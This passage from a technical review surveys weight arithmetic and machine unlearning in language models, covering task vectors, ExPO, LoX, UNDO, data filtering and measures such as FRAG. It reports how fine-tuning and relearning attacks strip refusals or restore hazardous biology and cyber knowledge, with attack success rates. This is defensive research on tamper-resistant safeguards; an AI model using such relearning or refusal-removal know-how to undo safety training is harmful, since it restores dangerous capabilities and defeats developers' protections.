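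Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and compared several ways of making the original model less toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic text | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 1.8% | 17.2 |
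| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction changed nothing, so the task vector's effect must have come from its direction. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs by destroying the model's ability to write.

The method has been less reliable on newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that subtracting an ordinary toxicity vector from Llama 2 7B could not reduce toxicity much without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that task vectors share, whatever the task. It estimated that component using seven other models, fine-tuned on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracted only the part of the vector specific to toxicity. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the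 other tests.

Task vectors also seem poorly suited to removing particular texts. In Fan and colleagues' tests on news articles, subtracting one raised the verbatim recall score from 58.3 to 77.4. On books, it left the score almost unchanged at 99.3.

*Contrastive weight steering*, which Fierro and Roger introduced in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), removes the common component by training two copies, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite:

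$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{good}}-\theta_{\text{bad}}).$$

Suppose training on honest answers changes two weights by $(0.3,0.2)$, and training on flattering answers in the same format changes them by $(-0.3,0.2)$. The change in the second weight comes only from the format, so it cancels when we subtract the flattering update from the honest one, which gives $(0.6,0)$. The formula is the same as for a safety vector, but here the two checkpoints differ only in the behaviour of interest, provided the datasets match in everything else.

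Fierro and Roger used this method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The change often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than adding a vector to the activations did. The method also partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals caused by fine-tuning on a task, while keeping the gains on that task.

### Going past the aligned checkpoint

The same arithmetic can use the pre-intervention checkpoint as the repeller. If safety training moved the weights from $\theta_{\text{earlier}}$ to $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$, a developer can continue along the same line:

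$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{earlier}}).$$

ExPO, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is weight averaging with more than 100% of the newer model. Setting $\alpha=0.3$ adds another 30% of the change training made, so a weight that training moved from 2.0 to 2.5 goes to 2.65. Zheng, Wang and colleagues argue that training usually stops short of the best point on the line through the old and new weights, partly because a KL penalty holds the model near its start.

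The optimum under that penalty has log-probabilities equal to the reference's plus $r/\beta$, apart from a constant. If log-probabilities changed linearly with the weights, extrapolating by $\alpha$ would turn $r/\beta$ into $(1+\alpha)r/\beta$, which gives the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.5$, that penalty is a third weaker. Real networks follow this only roughly, but it suggests that extrapolation weakens the pull toward the old checkpoint and amplifies the reward's effects, including those of any errors in it.

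ExPO improved all twelve open models that Zheng and colleagues tried, without further training. The largest gain on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was for InternLM2-20B, whose win rate rose from 36.1% to 46.2%. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, it rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. Much of that model's improvement therefore probably came from longer answers, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the method can amplify such a bias. ExPO helped most when training had been short. A model trained on a fifth of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3% on the corrected measure, higher than the 17.3% scored by a model trained on all of the data. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) found that extrapolation also works after supervised fine-tuning.

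In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used extrapolation to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. They split alignment's change to each weight matrix into directions, ordered by size, and extrapolated only along the largest few. Six were enough to reproduce the aligned model's refusals. With $\alpha=1.25$, the change along those directions becomes 2.25 times as large, so later training has more to undo. They applied the method to a Llama 2 model aligned with DPO, then fine-tuned the model on several datasets.

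| Later fine-tuning | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Training to adopt an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |

Accuracy on mathematics fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%, and helpfulness on Dolly rose slightly. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data did better on three of the five datasets, but an attacker who controls the training can leave the refusals out.

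These results give some support to pushing a model away from its pre-intervention checkpoint, though they come from one model and 100 harmful prompts. They also fit poorly with Ji's rebound experiments, in which models with more safety training ended up less safe after training on harmful answers. When Perin and colleagues varied the amount of alignment data, attacks after mathematics training succeeded 33% of the time against the model with the least alignment data and 15% of the time against the model with the most.

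### How far the weights move

Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB use losses defined on the model's output probabilities, while circuit breakers and RMU use losses defined on its activations. None of these losses sets a target for how far the weights should move from the reference, so the weights move as far as it takes to satisfy the loss. Weight arithmetic does move the weights by a set amount, but developers choose the multiplier by testing how the resulting model behaves.

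The distances can be very small. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues applied several methods to a Llama model with about a billion weights and measured how far each moved it. The recall score measures how much of the material it was trained to forget the model still reproduces, averaged over three sizes of TOFU forget set.

| Method | L2 distance | Recall score | General performance |
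|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.086 | 0.199 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.57 | 0.123 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.486 |

Selective pruning zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Gradient ascent moved the weights only slightly farther than NPO did but reduced the model's general ability far more. NPO and pruning had almost equal results on both scores, although pruning moved the model about 160 times as far. Brief further training restored more of the forgotten material in the NPO model than in the pruned one, a difference that did not appear in either score.

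## Moving the weights away to make unlearning last

Selective pruning may have resisted relearning better than NPO because it moved the weights much farther. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, argue that distance protects unlearning in general, and they built methods that push the weights away. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, damage an unlearned model's weights and then train it to behave as it did before the damage. Because both teams changed the weights deliberately and measured what returned, their results are better evidence about causes than a comparison of methods that happen to move the weights different distances.

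### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui and colleagues chose image classifiers because researchers can train one without the data to be forgotten. That isn't practical for a language model's knowledge of pathogens, because nobody can list every document that taught it about them. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers can delete 500 of the 50,000 training images and train a new network on the rest. This takes about three hours on one graphics card for ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about 11 million weights.

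The researchers chose 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes, which a network often mislabels unless it has trained on them. A network would probably correctly label a typical photograph, such as an airliner against a blue sky, even if it had never seen it, so a correct label after unlearning would not show that the network remembered the photograph. The network retrained without the 500 atypical photographs labelled slightly under half of them correctly.

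They then applied ten unlearning methods to a network trained on the full dataset. Several brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to about 50%, close to the retrained network's. These included SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling, which trains on the forgotten images with a new random label at every step. But when they fine-tuned these networks on the retained images alone, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the retrained network at about 50%.

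The networks can't have learned those labels from the retained images, or the retrained network would have learned them too. The information must have survived unlearning, which makes this as clear a case of reversion as Deeb and Roger's test with historical dates. The gap was even wider when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. The retrained network's accuracy on them stayed very low, while many of the unlearned networks again approached 100%. Even tampering attack resistance (TAR), which trains a network to resist later fine-tuning by simulating it, gave no extra protection.

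Part of the effect depends on which images are used for relearning. For SCRUB, when the researchers replaced the retained images with test images the network had never trained on, it recovered less of the forgotten material. One possible explanation is that the old weights fitted the retained images almost perfectly, so training on them again pulls the network towards its old solution, which also fitted the forgotten images. This would be spontaneous attraction, but the researchers measured distance from the old weights only before relearning. Their results therefore don't show whether the weights moved back or the network produced the same labels with different weights.

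### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the original network and each unlearned one to find out why some methods resisted better than others. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling had moved the weights very little. Two methods that resisted better had moved them farther. Both fine-tune on the retained images while shrinking the weights, one with ordinary weight decay and the other with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Fine-tuning without shrinking the weights did not make the network forget at all.

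They also tested linear mode connectivity by measuring accuracy along the straight line between the original network and each unlearned one. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the whole line. For the network retrained from scratch, accuracy collapsed partway (a "loss barrier"), even though that network had started from the same random weights as the original. The two methods that shrink the weights also produced loss barriers.

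These are correlations across a few methods that differ in many other ways. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar association between distance and resistance in language models, but there too the distance was a side effect of the method. Siddiqui and colleagues went on to create distance and barriers directly.

### Noise, a distance reward and a barrier

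Their simplest remedy, Weight Distortion, adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained images. Across ResNet-18's 11 million weights, the noise moves the network an L2 distance of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx66$. In the widest layers, which hold most of the weights, the noise is about as large as the random values a new network would start from, because a common initialisation also gives those layers a standard deviation of about 0.02.

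The second remedy, Weight Dist Reg, rewards distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ in the loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2.$$

The reward pushes the weights directly away from the original weights $\theta_0$ with constant strength, so it extends whatever movement they have already made. Like the loss in gradient ascent, the reward has no upper limit, and only the loss on the retained images keeps the weights from moving away indefinitely.

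Both remedies disturb the whole network without using the forgotten images, and rely on the retained images to preserve or rebuild the knowledge it should keep.

The third remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), tries to create a barrier halfway between the two networks:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-0.001\,L_{\text{all}}\!\left(\frac{\theta_0+\theta}{2}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{all}}$ is the loss on both retained and forgotten images. Training improves the current network on the retained images and makes the network at the midpoint worse on both sets. To stop the second term from growing without limit, the researchers ignore it whenever the midpoint's loss exceeds 50.

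Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights farthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than any other method but left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that L2 distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does. A barrier on one straight line is a weak obstacle because fine-tuning can follow a curved path around it.

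The ranking changed in other experiments. CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, when the researchers reused the settings from the smaller network. They suspect the settings caused the vulnerability, but a defence this sensitive to tuning could fail without warning. Still, applying either CBFT or Weight Dist Reg after another unlearning method usually made that method more resistant.

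The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. This is a practical drawback, and it makes the results harder to interpret. Atypical photographs are likely to be among the first that a weakened network gets wrong, so some of the apparent resistance may be a general loss of accuracy. Comparing the methods at equal test accuracy would help separate the two effects.

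Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine shrinkage, noise and gradient ascent in every training step:

$$\theta_t=a\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-a)\,n_t-\eta\,g_{\text{retain}}+c\,\eta\,g_{\text{forget}}.$$

Here $n_t$ is the fresh noise, the two $g$ terms are gradients of the losses on the retain and forget sets, and $\eta$ and $c$ set the size of the steps. Even slight shrinkage adds up, so with $a=0.999$ only about 37% of the original weights' direct contribution remains after 1,000 steps.

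They score the result by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten data and adding up its excess error at each step. If the excess error is 2, 1 and 0.5 over three steps, the score is 3.5. If it is 2, 0.2 and 0, the score is 2.2, which correctly reflects faster relearning. But a model that starts with an excess error of 10 and recovers completely at the next step scores 10. Unlearning can therefore also score well by making the initial answers very bad, even if the effect disappears at once.

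### Two students with the same outputs

Most unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as though it had never seen the forgotten data. Lee and colleagues tested whether perfect success at this would be enough. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, which they call the oracle, on English alone.

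They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The KL divergence between the two models fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never learned it. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized student to copy the same oracle.

Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker might. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, but the student that started from random weights learned it at almost the same speed as the oracle. The pattern was the same in larger models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

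Both students agreed almost perfectly with the oracle, on the forgotten material as well as the rest, so no test based only on their answers could have revealed the difference.

Developers don't normally have an oracle, and if they did, they could deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these with RMU, with gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, and with MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for every token. They then distilled each teacher into a student that started from random weights. The students relearned the forgotten material more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the oracle.

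The benefit was limited when the teacher was weak. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt left its teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better than RMU's did.

Distillation works because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs is unlikely to reach it. The method also needs very few labels. The initial unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used ordinary unlabelled text. The disadvantage is that it requires training a whole new model.

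### UNDO

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from damaged weights instead of random ones. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), has three steps:

1. Apply an unlearning method such as MaxEnt to the original model. The result, $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$, is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

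3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's output probabilities until it recovers the wanted abilities.

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of −0.20 becomes $0.4\times0.50+0.06\times(-0.20)=0.188$. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. At $\alpha=\beta=1$, noise completely replaces the student's old weights.

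When $\beta=0$, step 2 only shrinks the weights, so the student's L2 distance from the teacher is $\alpha$ times the length of the teacher's weight vector. Raising $\alpha$ increases both this distance and the damage to the student, so distillation takes longer to repair it.

In the language and arithmetic experiments, the researchers stopped distillation when the student had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Higher $\alpha$ made the student more resistant to relearning. For Korean, the benefit was visible at $\alpha=0.2$ and grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, while arithmetic needed $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 to improve meaningfully. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. $\beta$ mattered much less, and shrinking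 the weights without adding noise could also work.

UNDO also resisted long relearning attacks better than the other methods in the comparison. One of these, UNDIAL, uses distillation to unlearn but doesn't damage the weights first.

The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects related to biological and cyber weapons. They couldn't repair the model after heavy damage, as its scores on the general knowledge test MMLU show:

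| $\alpha$ (with $\beta=0$) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha=0.6$ the model did no better than guessing, so the researchers used $\alpha=0.25$. UNDO then slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, with either MaxEnt or RMU teachers, but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the smaller experiments.

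Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion used to pretrain Gemma, whereas the Korean experiment needed about 35% of the pretraining data at $\alpha=0.6$. For Gemma, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford that and would have the original data, but whether it would work at this scale is still a guess.

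### Models that never learned the material

If developers filter dangerous documents out of the pretraining data, no earlier version of the model has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. Filtered models also provide the baseline that relearning tests often lack, because they never learned the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter used a list of terms linked to biological threats and removed about 8% of pretraining documents. The filtered models kept their general abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't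 raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

Filtering has a different weakness. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Circuit breakers blocked this, so the two defences worked well together, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage defeated every combination.

Smaller models allow closer comparisons between data filtering and unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens as well as whole documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. At 1.8 billion weights, a model unlearned with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to reach that level as a model trained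 with the medical tokens removed. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text, but it made up most of the difference almost immediately.

Filtering can be combined with other defences. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent usually damages a finished model badly, but here the ordinary steps could repair much of the damage as it occurred.

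The table below gives the results for their largest models, which have about a billion weights. The middle column shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to medical questions. The last column shows how much fine-tuning it needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers.

| Method | Extra loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
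| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU produced the worst medical answers, yet its effect was nearly as easy to undo as that of filtering alone. After gradient ascent during pretraining, catching up took about 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

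These figures don't necessarily contradict the resistance to 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style. A model can probably learn those long before it learns many facts.

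Glarou and Jaggi also tried using an early checkpoint of the same model as an attractor. They trained the model to reproduce, on medical text, the predictions it had made before it learned much medicine. In their smallest models, plain gradient ascent gave a better trade-off between resistance and general ability, even though the early checkpoint is in principle a good reference because it lacks the unwanted knowledge.

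### Distance, damage and retraining

The oracle experiment gives the cleanest causal evidence. The two students had the same teacher, data and training schedule, and they ended up with nearly the same outputs, so their different relearning speeds must come from their starting weights. The experiment also shows that retraining alone doesn't make unlearning last. The bilingual student relearned Korean quickly even after a full pass of distillation at the same peak learning rate as its pretraining.

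The effect of damage is harder to isolate. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little of the forgotten knowledge. But damage doesn't always slow relearning. In one variant of their method, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and gradient ascent share the optimizer's stored state, which raised the loss on biology papers by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when the states were separate. Yet nearly all of the additional medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so the damaged model was no harder to re-teach.

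In UNDO and Weight Distortion, a larger $\alpha$ or more noise moves the weights farther, but it also harms the model more and requires more training to repair it. Weight Dist Reg comes closest to changing distance alone, but the network also trains on the retained images throughout, and its test accuracy falls. Siddiqui and colleagues show that rewarding distance can make unlearning last longer in image classifiers, but not that the distance itself causes this.

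Distance alone can't make unlearning last. Suppose a network's unlearning is easily reversed. Shuffling the units in each layer, along with their connections, would move the weights far from the original and probably create a loss barrier between the old and new weights. By both of Siddiqui's measurements, the forgotten data would then seem to be permanently gone. But shuffling doesn't change the network's function, and the network would relearn the data just as fast, because training treats the units the same way whatever their order.

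A more plausible explanation is that noise and shrinkage disrupt everything stored in the weights, while retraining restores only the abilities its data exercise. Distance would then be a by-product of doing enough damage. Researchers could test this by making two edits that move the weights equally far, one to the weights the model relies on for the forgotten data and one to other weights. They would then retrain both models by the same amount and compare them at equal general ability.

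If this explanation is right, the same process could also erase refusals. A developer who damaged an aligned model and repaired it with only encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems might remove both its knowledge of pathogens and its habit of refusing to help with nerve agents. Distilling from the aligned model on harmful requests as well should help preserve the refusals, but neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured refusals.

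## Does distance from the old checkpoint predict reversion?

If Siddiqui and colleagues are right that distance makes unlearning harder to reverse, a developer could measure how far a model has moved from the original and predict whether the forgotten material will return. This would save time, because even a short relearning test takes about half an hour on a model with a billion weights, and developers would have to repeat it for each kind of data an attacker might use.

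### What a useful predictor must do

A predictor has to rank working models by how much of the forgotten material later returns. Its results can be misleading for models that regain little because they are broken and no longer do anything well, or because they never forgot the material.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues built an example of the second kind. They added random noise to many of the weights in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which moved it an L2 distance of 404. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on harmless data lowered it to 53.5%. The model had hardly unlearned anything, but it would seem robust to anyone who looked only at the distance or only at how much accuracy returned.

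### Thirty models

The main test used the TOFU benchmark of invented authors and excluded noisy and collapsed models. Chen and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which gave 30 models. The methods were NPO, RMU, selective pruning, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and the researchers' own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP).

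They then trained each model for one pass over the forget and retain sets together and measured how much its recall rose. Their recall score is the share of an answer that the model can complete without help. If a model must be given the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer before it reproduces the rest exactly, it scores 0.25.

The table shows rank correlations between two predictors and the rise in recall. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always regained less recall. The second predictor, the researchers' own forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), is based on which weights changed rather than how far they moved.

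| Models | L2, all methods | L2, without FRP | FRAG, all methods | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both sizes | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

L2 distance is a weak predictor of reversion here, and it works mostly by separating the pruned models, whose weights moved much farther, from the others. Among the nine unpruned models of each size, models that had moved farther tended to regain more, with a correlation of +0.25 for the smaller Llama and +0.52 for the larger one. This doesn't show that distance does harm, because removing more authors both moves the weights farther and leaves more to relearn.

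### Which weights changed

FRAG starts from the original model. In a linear layer, the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ and adds the result to output $i$. Let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the average size of that input on the forget and retain sets. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, the score is

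$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1. The first weight's input averages 2 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, and the second weight's input averages 0.5 and 2. Then $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$. Setting only the first weight to zero gives $D=(1,0)$, a FRAG of about 0.94 and an L2 distance of 1. Setting both to zero gives $D=(1,1)$ and a larger L2 distance of 1.41, but a FRAG of 0.

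The reason to expect this score to work comes from the gradient. If $z_i$ is the layer's output and $L$ the loss on the new training data, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j.$$

If input $j$ is zero on every training example, the gradient of its weight is also zero, so the weight doesn't change. If unlearning removed a weight that mattered only for the forgotten authors, training on other authors won't restore it. This argument holds only for small changes, because training can alter earlier layers and make the input nonzero again. It's also much weaker against an attacker who has the forget set, since that text makes the input nonzero immediately.

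FRP applies the same idea by zeroing weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, with some preference for large weights. Chen and colleagues compared it with selective pruning on the smaller Llama, at nearly equal distances and with a forget set covering 10% of the authors.

| Method and share of weights removed | L2 distance | General performance | Rise in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
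| Selective pruning, 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.539 | 0.173 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.483 | 0.079 |
| Selective pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.366 | 0.049 |

At almost the same distance, FRP models regained less than half as much. They were also more damaged, which could explain part of the difference. But in a separate comparison at matched general performance, FRP models regained between a fifth and a half as much as RMU models. I think these controlled comparisons are the paper's best evidence that distance alone doesn't determine what returns.

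The correlations for FRAG are less reliable. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's model-by-model results reproduces the L2 figures for each size exactly, but for FRAG without the FRP models it gives only about −0.3 at each size, not the reported −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding in the published scores can't explain the gap. The reported figures may use a different version of FRAG, because one table's description of the version that scored −0.92 leaves out the division by retain-set activity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates pruned models from unpruned ones much better than it ranks the unpruned ones.

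FRP's resistance also came with a loss of general knowledge. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, FRP lowered the score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%. The resistance isn't permanent either. After ten training passes over the forget and retain sets, recall reached 0.75 in an FRP model, 0.82 in an NPO model and almost 1 in an RMU model, compared with 0.37 in a model that had never seen the forgotten authors.

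A rival account also explains reversion by which changes unlearning makes, but it considers changes to activations instead of weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that relearning easily reverses changes along the main directions in which activations vary, while changes along minor directions largely survive.

### Resistance or collapse

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* offers a way to detect broken models by estimating the Fisher information for each weight before and after unlearning. It calculates the relative change on three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. If the Fisher information changes about as much on the generic text as on the material to forget, the unlearning method has probably damaged the whole model.

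The paper applied this measure to removing hazardous knowledge from a Llama 3.1 8B model, then fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of it to see how much accuracy returned.

| Models | Fisher change on forget text | Fisher change on generic text | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three barely changed | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Five changed but still working | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
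| Three broadly damaged | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The barely changed and broadly damaged models would look equally resistant if researchers measured only regained accuracy. Researchers can distinguish them by also measuring how much each model changed on generic text.

Across all 11 models, those that changed more on the forget text also recovered more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation should be negative if change on the forget text protected against relearning. But the models that barely changed had lost almost no accuracy, so they had almost none to regain. That alone would produce much of the correlation. A fairer test would divide the accuracy each model regained by the accuracy it lost, at least for models that lost a meaningful amount.

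### Paths between models

For language models, a loss barrier between the old and new weights predicts reversion no better than distance does. On the smaller Llama, Chen and colleagues found barriers only with selective pruning. None of the 42 models unlearned with FRP or the three methods that don't prune had one, yet the FRP models resisted relearning much better than the others.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) also followed the straight line from original models to unlearned ones. The models often kept the old knowledge for much of the way and then lost it over a short stretch. They first stopped reproducing text word for word and later lost the underlying knowledge. A model halfway along the line can behave almost exactly like the original, so equal steps in weight distance don't mean equal amounts of forgetting.

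Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of several unlearned models along a curve joining two NPO solutions. The averaged model resisted relearning from Wikipedia text better than ordinary NPO did, which they attribute to a smoother loss landscape. Greater distance seems an unlikely explanation, because an average can't be farther from the original than the farthest model in it, although they didn't report the distances.

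### The symmetry objection

Rescaling a network's layers, like shuffling its units, moves the weights without changing what the network computes. But rescaling can change how fast the network learns, while shuffling does not.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. Developers can therefore multiply one layer's weights and biases by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs (*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, 2021). *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) extends this to any number of layers, provided the scaling factors multiply to one. Llama models use a different activation function, but pairs of their weight matrices can be rescaled in the same way.

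The two-weight network $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ computes the same function with weights $(1,1)$ as with $(10,\,0.1)$, although the two settings are an L2 distance of about 9.0 apart. Weights of $(100,\,0.01)$ also give the same function, at a distance of about 99 from $(1,1)$. Rescaling weights in this way could give an unlearned model an arbitrarily high score on a test that rewards distance from the old checkpoint, without removing anything more from the model.

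Rescaling is a second counterexample, after shuffling, to the idea that distance alone makes unlearning last. Distance could still correlate with lasting unlearning among models that come from ordinary training, where nobody rescales the layers to raise a score. A rescaled model may also relearn at a different speed. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, jump to distant weights with the same loss because training can be faster from there. *ARO* (2026) also notes that gradients can differ greatly between such points.

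The two-weight network shows why. At $x=1$, the gradient is proportional to $w_2$ for the first weight and to $w_1$ for the second. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the output by

$$\Delta f\approx-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The bracketed term is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so the rescaled network relearns about fifty times as fast, provided the steps are small enough not to overshoot. If a developer instead moved the weights from $(10,\,0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, the distance would be the same but relearning would be fifty times slower. An attacker could cancel that protection by raising the learning rate fiftyfold or by scaling the weights back.

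The objection also applies to FRAG. A large rescaling changes so many weights that it can outweigh a selective edit and lower the score, even though the rescaling doesn't change the model's behavior.

Tran and Woo derive a bound on relearning that doesn't refer to the original weights at all. For a convex loss and ordinary gradient descent, the total excess error during relearning is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\,\big(L_{\text{now}}-L_{\text{best}}\big).$$

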